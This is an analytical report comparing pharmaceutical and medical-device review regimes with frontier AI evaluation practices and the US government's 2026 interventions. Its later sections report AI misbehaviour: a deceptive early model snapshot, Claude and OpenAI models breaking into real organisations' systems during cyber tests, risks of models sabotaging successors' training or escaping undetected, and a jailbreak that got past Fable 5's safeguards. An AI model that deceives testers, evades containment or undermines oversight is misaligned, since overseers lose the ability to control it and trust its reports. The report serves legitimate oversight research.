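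Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before the drug is approved. The company must report on the trial's progress every 180 days, and it breaks the law if it fails to pursue the trial with due diligence. The FDA also has a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval if the trial fails or the company does not carry it out.

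These changes deal with slow companies and slow withdrawals. Starting a trial early matters because once doctors can prescribe the drug, patients may refuse to join one where they might get a placebo. The law does less about doubtful surrogate measurements, the main objection to Aduhelm. The FDA still has to judge whether a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and it can still overrule its advisers.

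### One-month and two-month reviews

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced vouchers that would entitle selected drugs to a decision in one to two months. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists the priorities that could earn one, including public health crises, innovative treatments, American manufacturing and affordability. Companies with vouchers got rolling review and more frequent contact with FDA staff. Reviewers would also discuss each drug with senior officials, in a meeting modeled on those where cancer specialists plan a patient's treatment.

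*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that by 12 November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 national priority vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. The best-documented example is Foundayo, a weight-loss pill from Eli Lilly. The FDA approved it 50 days after filing, the fastest approval of a new molecular entity (a drug with a new active ingredient) in 24 years, according to the agency's *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002* (2026).

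"Filing" here means the end of the initial check. The FDA received the application on 20 January 2026 and approved it 71 days later, on 1 April. The ordinary deadline was 20 January 2027, so the voucher saved up to 294 days. The 71 days leave out some of the work, because Reuters listed the pill among drugs whose approval process had begun on 15 January, five days before the FDA received the application.

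Some of the saving came from cutting idle time, and some from doing less work. The news agency AP (2026) spoke to seven current or recent FDA employees, all anonymous. Lilly had asked the agency to finish the initial 60-day check in one week, and the two sides agreed on two weeks. One person involved said that important data on the drug's chemistry appeared to be missing, and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The health department would not discuss the details. If the account is right, the FDA not only did work in parallel but also weakened a safeguard it had kept for more than 30 years.

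The FDA also left several questions about Foundayo until after approval. In its approval letter, the FDA required Lilly to carry out these studies, among others:

| Question | Final report due |
|---|---|
| Does the drug cause heart attacks, strokes or liver injury? | July 2026 |
| How long does food stay in the stomach, and does that make anesthesia dangerous? | March 2029 |
| Does the drug pass into breast milk? | June 2029 |
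| What happens to mothers and babies after exposure in pregnancy? | June 2038 |
| Does a rare thyroid cancer become more common? | August 2043 |

The thyroid study will run for at least 15 years, so no reasonable review could have waited for it. But the heart and liver trial was due to finish in the month of the approval, with a report three months later. Under the ordinary deadline, or even the shorter one for priority drugs, the FDA would have had that report before deciding. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that the trial found no sign of liver damage and showed that Foundayo was no worse for the heart than the comparison treatment. The FDA could not have known this on 1 April, and a bad result would have come after patients had started taking the pill.

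FDA reviewers did sometimes slow the process down. Reuters found that they postponed a decision on Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield by more than a month after reports of serious side effects, including a death. They also delayed a drug for a rare blood disorder by two weeks because of doubts about its trial data and its potential for abuse. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a professor of health policy at the University of Pennsylvania, called it "a very good sign" that the agency was willing to wait. Of the six decisions the FDA had issued by 1 April, all but one were approvals.

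Twelve approvals are far too few to measure safety, and they are not a typical sample. Two people told AP that FDA staff had deliberately chosen early candidates they could review quickly. The first approval was a generic antibiotic, and later ones included a higher dose of a drug already on sale. Quick decisions on such products are weak evidence of how long reviewers need for an unfamiliar drug.

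Peter Stein, who led the FDA's Office of New Drugs from 2018 to 2025, thinks two months is too short. He argues that companies take 7 to 12 years to develop a drug, so a few months for a thorough review is not unreasonable (Eglovitch, 2026, *DIA*). Stein lost his job in the Trump administration's staff cuts and may have reason to be critical, but others with long experience agree. Richard Pazdur, a former head of the FDA's drug center, stressed to Bloomberg Law that different applications need different amounts of time. Pazdur's objection is more useful than a fixed minimum would be, because a small trial in one disease may take less time to review than several large ones.

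Staff losses make a short review target harder to defend. The drug center lost a fifth of its staff in the year before January 2026, and *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an agency still short of people in November 2026. The 1992 fee law paid for more reviewers when it set deadlines, but the vouchers promised much faster reviews from a smaller staff, who also had other companies' drugs to review.

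Other critics worried about who chose the drugs and who approved them. Frank Pallone and Bernie Sanders, who lead the minority on the House and Senate committees that oversee the FDA, warned of corruption and "absurdly short" reviews, according to Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026). According to a letter to the FDA published by the consumer group CSPI (2026), the shortened reviews endangered consumers and political priorities influenced the choice of drugs. The White House had repeatedly announced vouchers alongside companies' promises to cut prices. The FDA maintains that its ordinary drug and vaccine centers made the final decisions, but AP's sources said senior leaders voted on approval and the reviewers had no vote.

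Makary left in May 2026, and by June the FDA had disbanded the council of senior officials. In November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the program, although the health department insisted it was continuing. Kuntz (2026) reports in *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* that nine drugs remained, including two versions of psilocybin for depression, and that career scientists were again setting the timetable.

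Fernandez Lynch called the vouchers "the worst of both worlds" because they invited political influence while many of the drugs might have qualified for an existing program. The last approvals offer some support for this. The council did not review daraxonrasib, a drug for pancreatic cancer, and the FDA approved it on a timeline typical of breakthrough cancer drugs. Eglovitch also reports that Kate Rawson, an editor who follows drug policy, thought that without the council the vouchers looked much like the FDA's real-time oncology review, which since 2018 has let companies send in trial results as they become available. Rawson nevertheless credited the vouchers with removing "administrative dead space" between the end of a trial and the application. That part seems worth keeping, since it doesn't reduce the time reviewers have to think.

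### Changes agreed in advance

All of these programs are designed for products that stay the same after approval. The maker of an AI-enabled medical device may want to retrain its software every few months, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new FDA review. A maker that updates its software faster than the FDA can review the changes would face the same certification lag as the computer vendors.

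Under the 2022 law, a maker can avoid this by submitting a *predetermined change control plan* with the original device. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks that the plan describe each intended change, include a protocol for developing and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release later versions that follow it without a new application.

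Suppose a hospital uses software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker expects to reduce false alarms by retraining it on data from more hospitals. Its plan might allow this only if the new version still catches at least 95% of real emergencies in test data it wasn't trained on, with no drop for any major group of patients. If the maker discovers that the software can also predict emergencies an hour ahead, it has to go back to the FDA, because doctors would be using the software for something new.

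The FDA therefore reviews an update once, in advance. American computer evaluators similarly let vendors keep a rating through new versions, but the evaluators still had to review the changes. Under a device plan, the maker runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed. This saves the most time when the maker knows what it wants to improve and can measure it. It is less suitable for open-ended retraining, where nobody can list the possible effects beforehand. The FDA also depends on the maker to keep honest records and to notice if the software does worse in real hospitals than in its tests.

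### What these designs depend on

Reviewers can decide quickly if they agree beforehand on what would count as success. The result of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine trial was easy to interpret because the trial counted cases of the disease, with 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Experts still disagree, however, about whether lowering amyloid in the brain shows that an Alzheimer's drug works. When the measure of success is in doubt, a shorter review leaves less time to resolve the disagreement, and accelerated approval may leave it unresolved for a decade.

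Fast-track and rolling reviews also depend on the product staying the same. The EMA could review the vaccine's laboratory data in October because the companies planned to sell the same vaccine in December. If they had switched to a different one in November, much of that work would have been wasted. A trial that finishes four years after approval is useful because doctors are still prescribing the same drug. Device makers can change their products, but only within limits that the FDA has already examined. AI developers who replace a model every two months would find it harder to meet this condition.

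Someone also has to answer the questions that a regulator postpones. The United States detected myocarditis because doctors reported cases and officials knew how many doses people had received, which they needed to calculate a rate. For Foundayo, the FDA decided that ordinary reports would not be enough to detect some of the risks, so it ordered separate studies and set a date for each study report. Companies have less reason to hurry with such studies once they are selling the drug, which is why Congress wanted confirmatory trials to begin before approval.

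Finally, the regulator has to be able to withdraw the product. Once pharmacies stop stocking a drug, patients stop receiving it, so withdrawal can still protect everyone who has not yet taken it, provided it happens soon enough. The FDA had the legal power to withdraw Makena, but it took two and a half years to do so after first proposing it, and doctors could keep prescribing the drug throughout.

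## Can model testing start earlier and continue after release?

Developers already do some testing while they are training a model and some after its release. But a result from an unfinished version or an older model saves time only if it also holds for the released model, and outsiders can seldom check this without the developer's help. Reviews of a whole company avoid the rush before each launch, though several of the first ones came out months after the period they described. A more basic objection to testing before release is that a model can do harm before then. In 2026, models broke into other organisations' systems while their developers were testing them.

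### Checkpoints and forecasts

Testers can start well before launch if they get checkpoints, the versions of a frontier model that the developer saves during months of training. A checkpoint can come from the first stage, called pretraining, when the model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. It can also come from later training, when the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools, refuse some requests and work through long problems.

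They can also use checkpoints to forecast what the finished model will be able to do. One recommendation in METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, is that developers predict a model's abilities and avoid building one that their protections cannot handle. METR points to research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), who found that performance on complex tasks often follows a smooth S-shaped curve, which results from weaker models can help to predict. A simple curve of this kind is

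log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b log₂(C)

where p is the success rate on a set of dangerous tasks, C is the computing power used in training so far, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants that testers estimate from the checkpoints. If the success rate rises from 10% to 20% when C doubles, b is about 0.81. After two more doublings, the formula gives a success rate of 56%. Someone who simply added ten percentage points per doubling would have expected 40%.

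Such a forecast greatly magnifies small errors in the early scores. If each of the two scores comes from 50 independent tasks, the 95% range for the final success rate runs from about 7% to 95%, even if the curve has exactly the right shape. With 5,000 tasks per score, the range would be about 49% to 63%. Testers can write thousands of short questions, but they have very few of the long, realistic tasks that matter most.

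Anthropic tried to build a forecast into its first safety policy. Its evaluations were supposed to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much computing power to reach the dangerous level, a margin the policy called a "buffer". A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, enough to go from 20% to 67% in the example above. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. It thought this mattered little while abilities improved fairly smoothly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still lists sudden changes in capabilities and tendencies as a limitation of its analysis.

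Later training can also make a forecast wrong, even if it was right when testers made it. Testers draw the curve on the assumption that the developer only adds computing power, but a model may also gain abilities from new tools or from practice on a new kind of task. Its tendencies can change even more easily. The deceptive early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, for example, behaved quite differently from the released model.

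Finding a dangerous ability in a checkpoint is therefore more useful than finding none. If a half-trained model can already guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, the finished one probably can too, and the developer has gained time to build safeguards. If the checkpoint can't, testers have to try again later. They could use early versions to explore, build harder tasks and choose their tools, then repeat a short set of decisive tests on the final model. This would have helped Apollo, which had only three days with Astra.

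Rolling drug reviews work on the same principle, but the drug stays the same, so a regulator can finish reviewing the toxicology section and set it aside. Model testers can't do this with their early results, because another round of training can affect almost any of them.

### Relying on results for a similar model

Developers save more time by not repeating an evaluation at all, as when OpenAI skipped its hardest biology tests for GPT-6 Luna. Their safety frameworks are supposed to specify when old results are no longer enough, and nine of the twelve that METR compared include some rule about when to run evaluations.

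Some early rules set numerical triggers for testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Newer frameworks rely much more on judgement. The table uses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, and OpenAI's of April 2025, which OpenAI has since said it will revise.

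| Developer | New public model | Model used only inside the company | Change to an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Separate analysis if it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | Analysis within 30 days of a finding that it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Left to the next Risk Report, unless the new version counts as significantly more capable |
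| OpenAI | Evaluation of every frontier model | Evaluation of agents that substantially advance the frontier | Evaluation if new features or conditions of use make the old reports inapplicable, or if an update brings unexpectedly large gains |
| Google DeepMind | Risk assessment at first release | Review of large-scale use once a model reaches certain levels of ability in AI research | Risk assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better |

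OpenAI's rule is the broadest as written, because it covers an unchanged model that people have started using in a new way. That would include Astra's always-on agents. Anthropic's policy is the most specific about time. All three companies decide for themselves what counts as "significant", "substantial" or "material". The old numerical thresholds were somewhat arbitrary, and effective compute is hard for anyone to measure, but an outsider could at least ask whether a developer had passed them.

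The choice of older model for the comparison also matters. Three successive upgrades that each raise a score by 20% raise it by 73% overall. A developer that compares each new model with the one just before it may never see a significant change, but would see one by comparing it with the last model that had a full evaluation. Anthropic's rule falls between these two approaches. The older model must have had a public risk analysis, but a system card can count as one, so a brief analysis could reset the baseline. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports reduce this risk because they must cover every publicly deployed model. The European Union's code of practice has its own allowance for models similar to one already assessed.

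METR's work on Claude Mythos 5 shows how much an outside tester can learn this way. In June 2026, METR ran the model on only 38 of its hardest software tasks and combined the results with what it knew about earlier models and a little information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR had hoped the tasks would quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but Mythos 5 did too well for that, solving some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It wanted more time, tests and information before being more confident.

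Reuse therefore gave METR a quick answer, but the answer relied on a trend, which is least reliable when a model departs from it. The maker of an AI medical device can skip a new review only if the FDA has already approved a list of permitted changes and the test each update must pass. Developers of frontier models have no such list and often could not write one, because they train a model to improve generally and find out afterwards what else it has learned.

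### Claude Mythos Preview and staged release

A developer can also release a model to a small, vetted group first and widen access as evidence comes in. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and did not offer to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to the model to large technology and security companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers had equally capable models. It said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

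The restricted period lasted 63 days, until Anthropic released a public successor, Fable 5, on 9 June.

Testers learned a good deal about the model's abilities in those two months. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. METR used an early version as a comparison when it tested Mythos 5. Software makers also got a head start on repairs. If Anthropic had released the model publicly on the first day, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws as soon as software makers did.

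The preview gave much less evidence about how the public would use such a model. The partners were mostly professionals trying to defend their own systems. They had little reason to ask for help with a biological weapon or to spend all night telling the model about a delusion. Even a large number of uneventful sessions can leave room for rare problems. If nothing goes wrong in N independent sessions, the highest rate of trouble that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is about

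3 / N

because a problem with that rate has only a 5% chance of never appearing. After 100,000 clean sessions, the true rate could still be one in 33,000, which means about 3,000 incidents in the first 100 million public sessions. This also assumes that the public behaves like the partners, which it won't.

Outsiders can also gain access to a model released only to a small group. Bloomberg reported in April that a few unauthorised people had accessed Mythos Preview through an outside contractor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Anthropic could end that kind of access by closing an account because it hosted the model, but this would not work if someone had stolen the weights.

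The public also never got the model that the partners had tried. It got Fable 5, a new model that, in its Mythos form, generally did better than the early Preview checkpoint on METR's tasks. Testing the preview gave useful background for judging Fable 5, as testing an earlier drug of the same type might, but it was not a first stage of testing Fable 5 itself. Accelerated approval, by contrast, usually requires a further trial of the same drug. No regulator had set a question that Anthropic had to answer before widening access. The American government imposed or requested limits on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June, but after Anthropic had designed its own stages.

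Staged release still seems the best of these designs for finding problems that depend on real use, because a developer running the model on its own computers can halt the release at any stage. Staged release would be more convincing if developers said beforehand which results would lead them to halt it.

### Reviewing the company instead of the model

A reviewer can visit a company at regular intervals, regardless of launch dates, and assess everything the company is running. METR (2026) considers this more promising than assessing one model at release. The reviewer can examine unreleased models, internal monitoring and security, and apply what it learns to several later releases.

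METR first tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March and examines how likely the companies' own AI agents were to start operating outside their developers' control. METR drew on this work three months later in its quick assessment of Mythos 5, so the work carried over to a model that hadn't been released at the time.

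Anthropic's policy requires periodic Risk Reports, each describing the company's models as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. Each report must include internal models that Anthropic considers significantly more dangerous than those in earlier reports, and at a minimum any that carry out large-scale research without human involvement. The policy requires outside review only if the trust that oversees the company asks for it, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the report's public version leaves out important information.

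The August 2026 report shows how the delays add up. It describes Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2, which Anthropic judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The report was published by 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR then reviewed two of its sections.

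| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the coverage date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Coverage date | 0 |
| 14 August | Press coverage of the Risk Report | 30 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 48 |
| 20 October | METR reviews the section on misalignment | 97 |
| 5 November | METR reviews the section on automated research | 113 |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

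The three-month delay makes this conclusion less useful. A model's limited ability is reassuring only until the company builds a stronger one, whereas good monitoring might also protect against the next model. By 20 October Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1, and readers could not tell how much of METR's reassurance still applied.

The same problem is more serious in the second review. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk in July was low, but the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Because this warning came 113 days later, it lost much of its purpose.

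These were not unlucky dates. If a company launches a model the day after a coverage date, and the next coverage date is I days away, publication takes c days and outside review takes another r, then the public waits about

I + c + r

days for a reviewed account of that model. With reports every 90 to 180 days, 30 days to publish and 67 more for METR's first review, the wait is between 187 and 277 days. Anthropic has recently released a model about every 67 days, so two or more successors could appear first. The company's separate analyses shorten the wait for a model it considers significantly more capable, but not for a series of modest upgrades.

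A fixed schedule also allows more change between reports when progress speeds up. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in an ordinary year and 81-fold in a year at double the pace. Over six months, compute would grow threefold at the ordinary pace and ninefold at the faster one, so a six-month-old report at the faster pace would be as outdated as a year-old report at the ordinary pace.

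Late reviews can still improve a company's reasoning. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. When METR published the review on 8 May, partners had already been using Mythos Preview for a month, and the review did not apply to that model. But METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. A better argument about Opus 4.6 gives the company a better starting point for assessing its next model, provided that it keeps using that argument.

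Closer access reduced the delay considerably. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic said on 15 October it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic could not veto their published analysis. It did have a veto over the lighter October review, but did not use it and removed nothing.

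METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, only weeks after the period it describes. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore got current conclusions that they could not check. The earlier review was easier to follow, but its description of Anthropic was out of date.

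METR could publish its disagreement and wait for Anthropic to respond, but unlike a drug regulator, it could not order Anthropic to finish a study or withdraw a product.

### Harm before release

A powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, so a test just before launch comes too late to prevent some harms. A thief might steal the model, an employee might misuse it, or the model might pursue a goal that nobody gave it, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere. Testing just before launch assumes that a model becomes dangerous only at release. METR argued in January 2025 that this assumption comes from ordinary products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them.

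The period of internal use may also be the most consequential one for the strongest models. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to deploy the most advanced systems internally first. In its policy, Anthropic considers catastrophic sabotage most plausible in the near term from systems that AI companies use heavily themselves, since these could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their own safety.

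Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argued that a clever misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests.

Events in 2026 support part of this argument. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, before any decision about releasing them had come up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations built by an outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected.

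One of these cases dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it only in August, six months after releasing the model, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of records. In a much wider search, an initial scan of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found no further cases as serious. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites. It called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

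In the four cyber cases, a model told to attack a simulated target attacked a real one after people made a mistake. None of this amounts to the misaligned model Hobbhahn has in mind, but the cases show that earlier testing carries a risk, because testers run a less finished model, often without its usual safeguards. Testers therefore need secure environments before they get more time. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter containment and monitoring all help, but that people will struggle to contain a system far more intelligent than they are. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* adds that developers may find it very hard even to detect an attempted escape.

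Hobbhahn's claim that release is no longer the important barrier still goes too far. Release multiplies the number of people who can misuse a model. If one person in a million would try to use it for mass violence, a company with 5,000 employees will probably have none, while a service with 100 million users will have about 100. METR itself accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms from misuse, and does not want companies to stop. The risk of sabotage by the model depends less on the number of users than on how much access and freedom the model has, and the agents a company runs internally may have the most of both.

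The two sides also disagree about what a developer can undo. A company can switch off a hosted model, although this does not reverse harm already done. It cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so for an open-weight model, release is the last chance to act. METR replies that training is also hard to undo, because a finished model is worth stealing even if nobody is using it. That is a good reason to secure the weights early, but they may never be stolen, and publishing them makes them available to every attacker.

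In the United States, a company needs permission to sell a drug, but long before that it has to submit its plans for the first human trial to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the trial. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an outside check before a company starts using a new model widely among its own staff or gives it substantial freedom to act. Anthropic reviews models before internal deployment, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra when it suspected the model had Critical cyber ability, but in both cases the company ran the check itself. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a more dangerous internal model starts after the company has put the model to use, whereas the FDA's 30 days run before the trial begins.

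## What review periods do governments set, and how have they worked?

Neither the United States nor the European Union makes a developer hold back a frontier model for a fixed number of days while a government tests it. An American order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, as appropriate for most evaluations. The American government has gone well beyond its order. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic's best models off the market and slowed OpenAI's next release, and it has published very little about what it tested in those weeks.

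### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary process with three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on a classified benchmark of its cyber abilities.
2. The developer can give the federal government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it "to other trusted partners".
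3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as banks and utilities can use the model to strengthen their defenses early.

The order also states that nothing in this process authorises a mandatory license or preclearance for new models.

Under the executive order's text, the 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* instead describes them as running up to the model's public release. If they did, a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations, might never need a review.

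The order sets no minimum review period, so a two-day review would satisfy it. It doesn't require the government to publish its findings, and it doesn't specify what happens if they are alarming. It covers only models with advanced cyber abilities. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, or that deceived its testers, would fall outside the process unless it also had those abilities.

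According to WIRED, officials also wanted the 30 days so they could find and address vulnerabilities before the public, and therefore attackers, got the model. A government that spends a month using a model to search its own networks for flaws will learn about some of the model's abilities, but it may not learn how easily outsiders can get past the model's safeguards.

### How 90 days became 30

The first version of the order allowed a review period of up to 90 days. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces that draft, whose section on frontier models is otherwise almost identical to the one Trump signed. Both versions are voluntary and contain the same sentence ruling out a license.

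Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but called off the ceremony that day. He told reporters he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI, had warned him that a voluntary review could slow innovation and might one day become mandatory. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* cites reports that technology companies had pushed to cut the 90 days to 14.

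The administration revived the order less than two weeks later, which WIRED credits to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, working with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the administration that their models were getting too powerful for it to put off an order forever. Trump approved the new version on 1 June because he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days.

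Thirty days was therefore a compromise, and nobody involved appears to have published an estimate of how long the tests would take. The three periods would have worked quite differently. Fourteen days is enough for METR's standard measurement of a model's abilities, which takes one to two weeks, but leaves little time to repair a safeguard and test it again. Thirty days allows a few rounds of repairs. Ninety days is longer than the average gap between releases at OpenAI (56 days) or Anthropic (67 days), so a government that reviewed every model for that long would still be reviewing one when the next arrived.

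In CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks calls the change to 30 days "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying releases. He also says officials had agreed to cover only models with a real jump in cyber ability, such as Mythos, and not every new version. If so, even a 90-day review would have delayed only a few models a year, though a series of small upgrades could then escape review.

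### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. This was the government's first major intervention, and it did not use the order's process.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
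| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government allows some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores both models |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
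| 3 August | The White House confirms that the voluntary framework is finished |

The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from accessing the two models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models completely. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

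The evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the exploit code, including the older and much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the Amazon report exposed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards but no new danger to the public.

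Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own analysis. But Anthropic reports that CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extremely strong, which supports the company's case. An official could justify a short pause as a prudent step while CAISI ran the tests it needed to reach this view. That is a weak reason, however, to recall a product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use, when a few days' work could have shown whether older models did the same thing.

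Anthropic seems to have spent most of the 18 days under export controls on repair and negotiation. It reviewed the Amazon report with the government, then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Nothing public suggests that CAISI used the time to evaluate Fable 5 more broadly. CAISI had less need to do so because the American government, UK AISI and several private organisations had already attacked the safeguards in the weeks before release. They and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours on these attacks, and none found a universal jailbreak.

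Government testing before release therefore did not prevent a government recall three days after release. No realistic review would have found every narrow jailbreak, since Anthropic itself expects people to keep finding them. But there was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before anyone withdraws a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. With such a standard, officials could have judged the seriousness of Amazon's finding much sooner.

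According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed an export license because it had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future releases. Anthropic also offered the government staff and computing power to help with its testing, and earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

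### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been briefing the government about GPT-5.6 for about a month before its planned release in late June. The company expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect to need government approval for each customer. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the preview on 26 June was limited to about 20 companies. Techopedia adds that Lutnick had reportedly called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to warn against a public release without approval.

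The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that CAISI tested the model in between, and that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer CAISI's questions. CAISI's tests and results are not public. More is known about other testers' work in the same period. Private firms were still attacking the safeguards, and OpenAI was fixing the weaknesses they found.

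The delay allowed some useful testing, though OpenAI might have done much of it anyway. Keeping GPT-5.6 from the public for 13 days was less disruptive than withdrawing a model that people already relied on. OpenAI still argued that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from the people defending computer systems.

The White House denied approving anything. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. That is formally correct, since OpenAI had acted on a request. But the request came while Anthropic's models were still off the market, so a company in OpenAI's position could reasonably conclude that refusing would be dangerous, whatever the order's wording.

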